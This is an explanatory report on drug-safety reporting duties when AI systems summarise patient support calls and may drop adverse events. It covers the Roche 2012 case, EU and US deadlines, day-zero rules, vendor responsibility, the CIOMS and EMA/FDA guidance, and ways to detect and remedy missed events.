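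What reviewers examine therefore matters more than how many records they get through. Reading all 10,000 summaries at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours and reveal none of the events that the summaries left out entirely. Listening to the 689 flagged calls and 200 random unflagged ones would take about 148 hours, but it would give reviewers a chance to find 95 of the 100 events. The random calls would also let them gradually estimate how many events the search misses.

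## Who is responsible for a missed event, and what do regulators require?

The drug company is responsible even if a contractor or an AI system missed the event. The company must still look for adverse events and report them on time when software writes the summaries. But the ICH guideline doesn't mention AI, so it is unclear when the time limit for reporting starts if the patient has spoken only to an AI agent.

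### The Roche case

A well-known failure of this kind involved no AI. During a routine inspection in early 2012, the drug maker Roche told inspectors from the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, about some 80,000 reports from an American patient support programme that nobody had assessed for reporting to European authorities. The reports included 15,161 deaths, according to EMA's press release from that June. Nobody knew whether those patients had died of their illnesses or a medicine had played a part.

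The programme helped patients with insurance and shipped their medicines. It recorded every death among its members, whatever the cause, because it had to manage their deliveries and reimbursement. The people who recorded the deaths, like the dispatch clerk in the invented refill call, needed the information for that work rather than for drug safety.

The inspectors also found problems with how Roche had evaluated and reported about 23,000 other suspected reactions and about 600 from clinical trials. Fox News later reported that a Roche spokesman had given a revised figure for the backlog of around 23,000 reports instead of 80,000. EMA had given the same number for the other suspected reactions, so the spokesman may have been talking about a different set of reports.

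EMA told Roche to report everything reportable immediately, to evaluate each of the 80,000 reports, and to submit a revised plan by 27 June, six days after the press release. Meanwhile, regulators checked whether the missing data changed what they knew about the medicines. EMA published the results in November 2013 in *European Medicines Agency finalises review of medicines concerned by Roche pharmacovigilance inspection*. The review covered 19 medicines with EU-wide authorisation and others with national ones. It found no important new safety concerns and no change in the balance of benefits and risks.

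The legal case took much longer. EMA opened an infringement procedure in October 2012 at the European Commission's request. It was the first case under the EU's rules on fines for drug companies, according to *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017), by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis. Roche risked a fine of up to 5% of a year's revenue (Gaffney, *EMA Investigation into Roche Adverse Event Reporting Failures Finds No New Risks*, 2013). EMA finished its first report in April 2014, but the Commission sent the file back in July 2015 for more investigation. EMA's second report followed in July 2016, by which time Roche had supplied more data and the medicines' authorisations still hadn't changed (EMA, *Infringement procedure against Roche*).

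The Commission closed the case without a penalty on 15 December 2017, as it announced in its *Pharma investigations* (2017). It was satisfied with Roche's corrections. The company had accepted all the inspection findings, according to EMA's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*.

The outcome was reassuring for patients, but it depended on Roche being able to go back to each report the programme had written down. If an AI summary leaves out a fall and the company then deletes the recording, it has no record of the fall to review.

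### Which deadlines apply?

The deadlines depend on how serious the event is and where it happened. Most of the rules concern suspected reactions, so for a support programme, someone first has to judge that the medicine could have caused the event.

| Event | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and unexpected | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious but already in the labelling | 15 days | Periodic report |
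| Not serious | 90 days, if it happened in the EU | Periodic report |

National authorities must meet the 15-day and 90-day limits, according to an EMA document on its compliance notices, and EU legislation sets the same limits for companies. The detailed instructions are in Module VI of the EU's good pharmacovigilance practices. Module VI predates the revised ICH guideline, and EMA planned to start updating the module in 2026. Until the update is finished, the current module applies wherever the ICH guideline refers to local requirements, according to EMA's implementation strategy.

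In the United States, the binding rule for most prescription drugs is 21 CFR 314.80, a federal regulation that requires companies to promptly review all adverse event information they receive from any source. Companies must also file periodic reports every quarter for the first three years after a drug's approval and then once a year. The FDA adopted the revised ICH text in March as *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026). This guidance describes what the agency expects but does not itself create a legal duty.

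Europe's change in definitions also affects how much a summary has to preserve. Under the current Module VI, all reactions from support programmes count as solicited, even if the programme only delivers medicines. The new definition of a support programme excludes services that only deliver medicines or hand out vouchers, as long as the company doesn't ask for medical information. Events from these services count as spontaneous reports, which imply a suspicion that the medicine caused the event.

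So if a patient tells a delivery-only service that she is dizzy, the dizziness is enough to suspect the medicine. If she tells a service that also has a nurse line, the assessor needs some reason to link the dizziness to the medicine, such as the recent dose increase. New programmes have had to use the new definition since 18 September 2026. Older ones may choose whether to switch, so two companies could treat the same remark differently for years.

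### When does the clock start?

The deadline runs from "day zero". The general rule in the ICH guideline is that day zero is the date on which any of the company's personnel, including service providers and other contractors acting for it, has enough information to meet the minimum criteria for a case. The deadline can therefore start running when a call-centre worker has that information, even if the drug-safety department does not.

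EMA's text of the guideline has different rules for some other sources:

| How the information arrives | Day zero |
|---|---|
| A patient tells an employee or contractor | The day that person has the minimum information |
| Someone posts it on the company's own digital platform | The day of the post |
| The company finds it on an outside platform during a planned review | The day a reviewer identifies a case that meets the criteria |
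| The company finds it in a scientific article | The day the company or its contractor identifies a case that meets the criteria |
| The patient or doctor adds medically relevant information later | For the follow-up report, the day the company receives it |
| The company corrects its own report without new information | No new day zero |

Suppose the refill call took place in the EU on 1 March. The support agent knew who the caller was and which medicine she took, and heard about the dizziness and the fall. Day zero is 1 March, whatever the AI wrote afterwards. If a safety assessor would have suspected that the medicine caused these apparently non-serious events, a report was due by 30 May.

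When an auditor listens to the recording on 20 June and notices the fall, the report is already three weeks late. If the caller had also mentioned a night in hospital, the report would have been due on 16 March, and the company would be more than three months late. But if a safety specialist calls back on 20 June and only then learns about a hospital stay, that is new information, and the company has until 5 July to report it.

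The case is harder when the company has already sent a report that mentions the dizziness but not the fall, and an internal review then finds the fall in the recording. The rule on corrections fits this better than treating the fall as new information, because the support agent heard about it on 1 March and no patient or doctor has told the company anything since. The company could still argue that the fall is new information because nobody in the safety team knew about it. Under the rule on corrections, the company doesn't get another 15 or 90 days.

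### What if only an AI agent heard the patient?

The guideline's general rule refers to "personnel", which ordinarily means people. If a caller speaks to an AI voice agent and no person listens, then on a literal reading the reporting period doesn't start until an employee or contractor sees the event. A summary that omitted the event could therefore postpone the deadline indefinitely, giving a company with a worse summariser more time to report.

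That result is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text. The rule covers service providers, so a firm that runs a voice agent for a drug company arguably obtains the information when its system records the call. The rule for the company's own digital platforms supports this reading, since the reporting period starts on the day of the post, even if no one has read it. Under the American regulation, the period starts at the company's "initial receipt" of the information, which also seems to depend less on whether a person has understood it.

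The platform rule could apply directly to a chatbot in a company's app, since the guideline's examples of digital platforms include apps and chat rooms. If it does, and a patient types "I fainted after the injection" on a Monday, that Monday would be day zero even if nobody opened the chat until Friday. But a private exchange with a bot may not fit the rule, because the definition refers to information passing "between users" and the instruction to screen platforms regularly seems to be meant for public posts.

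For other sources, however, the guideline starts the reporting period when someone recognises the event. If a company downloads thousands of forum posts for a planned study, the period starts only when a reviewer finds an event in them. A company could argue that recordings of AI calls are similar because it has received them but not yet reviewed them. The comparison is weak for a support programme, because the company invited the patients to enrol, set up the channel they are using, and should review everything that comes in under the guideline.

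The wording therefore doesn't settle when the reporting period starts. A cautious company would count from the day of the call, which is easy if it reviews calls quickly. Even if the literal reading is right and the period starts later, so that the report isn't late, the company would still be responsible for reviewing the call.

### Can a company pass the responsibility to a vendor?

A company can hire others to run the programme, take the calls and write the summaries, but it remains responsible to the regulator. Under the ICH guideline, the holder of the marketing authorisation (the licence to sell the medicine) is "ultimately responsible" for reporting on time, regardless of its contracts. Those contracts can determine which firm pays for a mistake, but they can't change the reporting deadline.

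Companies need contracts that require outside providers to pass adverse events on to them. The contracts should set out who does what and how quickly, and the partners should keep the handover short. If a call centre takes ten days to pass on a serious event, the drug company has only five days left to report it, because the 15-day deadline runs from when the call centre learned of the event.

These arrangements assume that the contractor knows it has something to pass on. A call centre whose contract requires it to forward every adverse event within one working day could do so for every event in its summaries and still not report the dizziness, which the summaries left out. A contract for AI summaries would also need to cover the recordings, including who keeps them, for how long, and who checks a sample.

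The drug-safety department may also not know about the AI. In the EU, each company must name a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance and keep a master file that describes its safety system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) requires the file's annex to list the medicines covered, the written procedures and the subcontracts. The list of subcontracts would include a firm that processes case reports, but it could easily miss a summarisation tool that the customer-service department bought to save typing, or that the call centre bought from a third firm.

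Whether the tool belongs in the file depends on what the company does with its output. If the safety team works from full transcripts, the tool is office software. If the team works only from summaries, the tool affects which events it sees, and the company seems to have little reason to treat the tool as less important than the call centre.

### What has to be written down?

The revised ICH guideline has a new requirement for what it calls organised data collection systems. These are planned activities that gather information about a company's medicine or a disease, and they include support programmes. A company that runs one without a formal study protocol should have a document that describes

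- its objectives;
- where the data come from;
- which data the company will collect or receive and review;
- how it will review them;
- how it will collect and manage adverse events and special situations.

An accurate document would show whether people or software review the recordings, the transcripts or only the summaries. In the EU, the qualified person has to oversee this document, and the company has to show it to regulators on request. An inspector could therefore learn from one sentence that the company reviews only the summaries, without listening to any calls.

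EMA asks less of programmes that were already running when the rule took effect. It asks for their objectives, sources and process for managing adverse events, but not which data the company reviews or how it reviews them. A full account of that process would probably have to mention AI summaries, but a company could describe how it handles events after finding them and leave out how it looks for them.

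Record-keeping rules have a similar weakness. The American regulation requires companies to keep records, including raw data, for ten years, but only for adverse events "known to" the company. EU rules require companies to keep safety data on a medicine for at least ten years after its authorisation ends. Neither clearly covers the recording of a call in which nobody noticed an event. A company that files the call under "delivery" might delete the recording after 90 days under its customer-service policy, without knowing that it contained the only evidence of an adverse event.

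The guideline also limits what the AI may add. Besides keeping the reporter's own words, companies should avoid inferences when they submit a case. They may record their own assessment but must identify it as theirs. So if the caller says she has felt dizzy "since the doctor put the dose up" and the AI writes that the higher dose caused it, the summary has attributed a medical opinion to her. If the safety team receives only the summary, it cannot put her own words into the report.

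### What does the guidance on AI add?

The fullest guidance is the December 2025 CIOMS report, which regulators, companies and academics wrote. The members wrote it in their own names, so it doesn't commit their institutions. It mostly contains principles because they expected detailed instructions to go out of date quickly. The report isn't law, so inspectors can't enforce it, but it is a reasonable guide to the questions they may start to ask.

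Its central idea is that supervision should match the risk, which depends on whether an error could seriously harm people and whether the AI works alone or with a person. For example, a summary that reminds a call handler what the patient wanted is low-risk if the safety team gets the recording anyway. The same summary is much riskier if an agent uses it to file and close the call. A company that assessed the summariser when buying it as a typing aid would have to reassess it before letting agents use it this way.

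CIOMS distinguishes between a "human in the loop", who reaches the decision together with the machine, and a "human on the loop", who checks what the machine has decided or produced. A reviewer who reads finished call summaries would count as on the loop, so the company would nominally have human oversight. For omissions, however, the reviewer's ability to see the source matters more than which label applies.

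The report also recommends testing under realistic conditions. Tests should cover the kinds of source the system will handle, different groups of patients and reporters, and a variety of medicines and events, and should identify when the system performs poorly. A vendor whose system handles support calls couldn't meet this standard by testing it on scientific articles, or only on clearly spoken calls in one accent. Companies should look at individual successes and failures as well as scores, and keep checking quality after the system goes live.

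Another CIOMS principle is openness about results. CIOMS wants developers to disclose what their test sets contained, how they chose them and what they counted as a correct answer, and to give examples of wrong output. The vendor case studies of patient conversations disclose much less than this.

Two of the report's eight worked examples are close to summarising calls. One uses language models to extract data for case processing, and the other uses generative AI to summarise a large store of safety documents. Both start with material that a company already treats as safety information. A call summary can leave out an event before the company has recognised it as safety information, and none of the eight examples focuses on that problem.

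EMA and the FDA issued ten short joint principles of their own in January 2026. They apply to AI throughout a medicine's life, including safety monitoring, and also call for oversight and testing in proportion to risk. Two others are relevant to omissions. Developers should define the context of use, meaning the exact job the AI does, and should manage the system over its whole life, which includes watching for a decline in performance. A test may never check for adverse events if the job is defined as "summarise customer calls", but it has to if the job is "give the safety team everything it needs from a call". These principles aren't binding either.

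### Is there an acceptable miss rate?

The ICH guideline tells companies to review all information from a support programme and makes no allowance for missing even a small percentage of events. CIOMS expects people to define their own acceptable level of performance, based on the task, before they use a system.

No test can prove that a summariser never loses an event, so a company has to choose a target miss rate above zero. But if the summariser then loses a reportable event, the report is still late, and the company can't defend itself by pointing out that its miss rate is within the target.

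People also miss adverse events, and the same rules apply whether a person or an AI misses one. Suppose a company's support agents fail to pass on 15 of every 100 adverse events, and an AI system would lose only five. Switching to the AI would clearly improve drug safety, but each of the five would be as much of a failure as each of the 15. The company might even feel safer keeping its agents, because an agent's lapse looks like an individual mistake, while an event missing from an AI summary may point to a fault that affects thousands of calls.

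A numerical limit would let companies compare vendors and force them to measure omissions, which hardly anyone now does for support calls. But an average can hide the loss of every report of one rare reaction, and a vendor could meet the limit by choosing an easy set of calls. If regulators set a limit, they would also need to specify the test, including how serious the events are and how reviewers find the ones the system missed.

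For now, requiring companies to know their own miss rate would be more practical. An inspector could ask how many call summaries people had checked against the recordings, how many events they found, and how many of those had reached the safety team. A company that can't answer has no basis to claim that its summaries are good enough.

### How would anyone find out?

Several routine checks would probably not reveal an omission. In reconciliation, companies and contractors regularly compare the list of cases one sent with the list the other received. This catches an email that never arrived. But if a summary left out the dizziness, the call centre never listed a case and the drug company never received one, so the two lists match.

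Checks on whether reports arrive on time have the same limitation. EMA contacts organisations about their reporting compliance, but only those that sent at least one valid report in the previous month, and it can judge only the reports it receives. A company whose summaries left out every adverse event from a programme could still have an excellent record of reporting its other cases on time.

A second report of the same event is more likely to expose the problem. The woman from the refill call might tell her doctor about the fall, and the doctor might report it to the company or the regulator. Companies already look for duplicates, because patients and doctors often report the same event. If a safety specialist notices that the patient belongs to the support programme and called two weeks before the doctor's report, the obvious next step is to listen to the call. In the Roche case, EMA couldn't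 tell at first whether doctors had already reported some of the unassessed events.

This route works best for serious events, since patients are more likely to see a doctor about them. It works least well for mild or puzzling symptoms, including early reports of a reaction that nobody has yet connected with the medicine.

Auditors and inspectors can find omissions directly by comparing recordings with summaries. They need to start with calls that produced no case, because completed case reports show only how well the company handled the events it found. An inspector might ask for the recordings of 50 "delivery" calls, but if only one call in 1,000 has a lost event, there is about a 95% chance of finding nothing. The inspector would probably learn more by asking how the company samples its own calls.

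### What happens after a company finds one?

The demands on Roche were typical. The company had to report what was already reportable, go through the rest of the backlog and change its procedures to prevent another such failure.

When a company finds a single missed event that meets the reporting criteria, it should report the event straight away and give the original day zero, even though this shows that the report is late. A safety specialist would normally also contact the patient for missing details, but months later the patient may not remember whether she felt dizzy before or after the dose went up.

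The company then has to work out where the event disappeared. The transcript may have had "busy" instead of "dizzy", or it may have been right and the summary wrong. Perhaps the summary included the fall, but the triage software searched a different field. The cause determines which other calls may have the same problem. A badly designed template affects every call since the company introduced it, whereas a speech-recognition error may mostly affect callers with a particular accent.

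One omission is weak evidence of how many others there are. Suppose a company has used the same system for 100,000 calls, and auditors check 200 of them at random and find one whose summary left out an event. The best estimate is that 500 summaries left out an event, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 2,750. At ten minutes per call, one person would need about ten years to listen to all 100,000. The company would have to search the transcripts with software first, and should use a different method from the one that failed.

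If that search finds 400 old events, the company has to assess them all at once, on top of its normal work. Roche faced the same problem on a larger scale, and its medicines were still under review more than a year after the inspection. A backlog can also distort the search for safety signals. If the company submits 60 reports of dizziness in a week, the medicine may appear to have suddenly become more dangerous, unless analysts use the dates when the events happened.

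After any repair, the company has to test the whole system again. Bryant (2026), a manager at the drug-safety software firm ArisGlobal, argues that companies have to demonstrate an AI system's reliability again with every new model version and every year it stays in use. His firm sells such systems, but this advice would make them more expensive to run. Calls containing events the old system missed are especially useful for these tests, though the company needs permission to keep the recordings for that purpose. It also needs to test other calls, because the missed events can show only whether the new version repeats the old mistakes.
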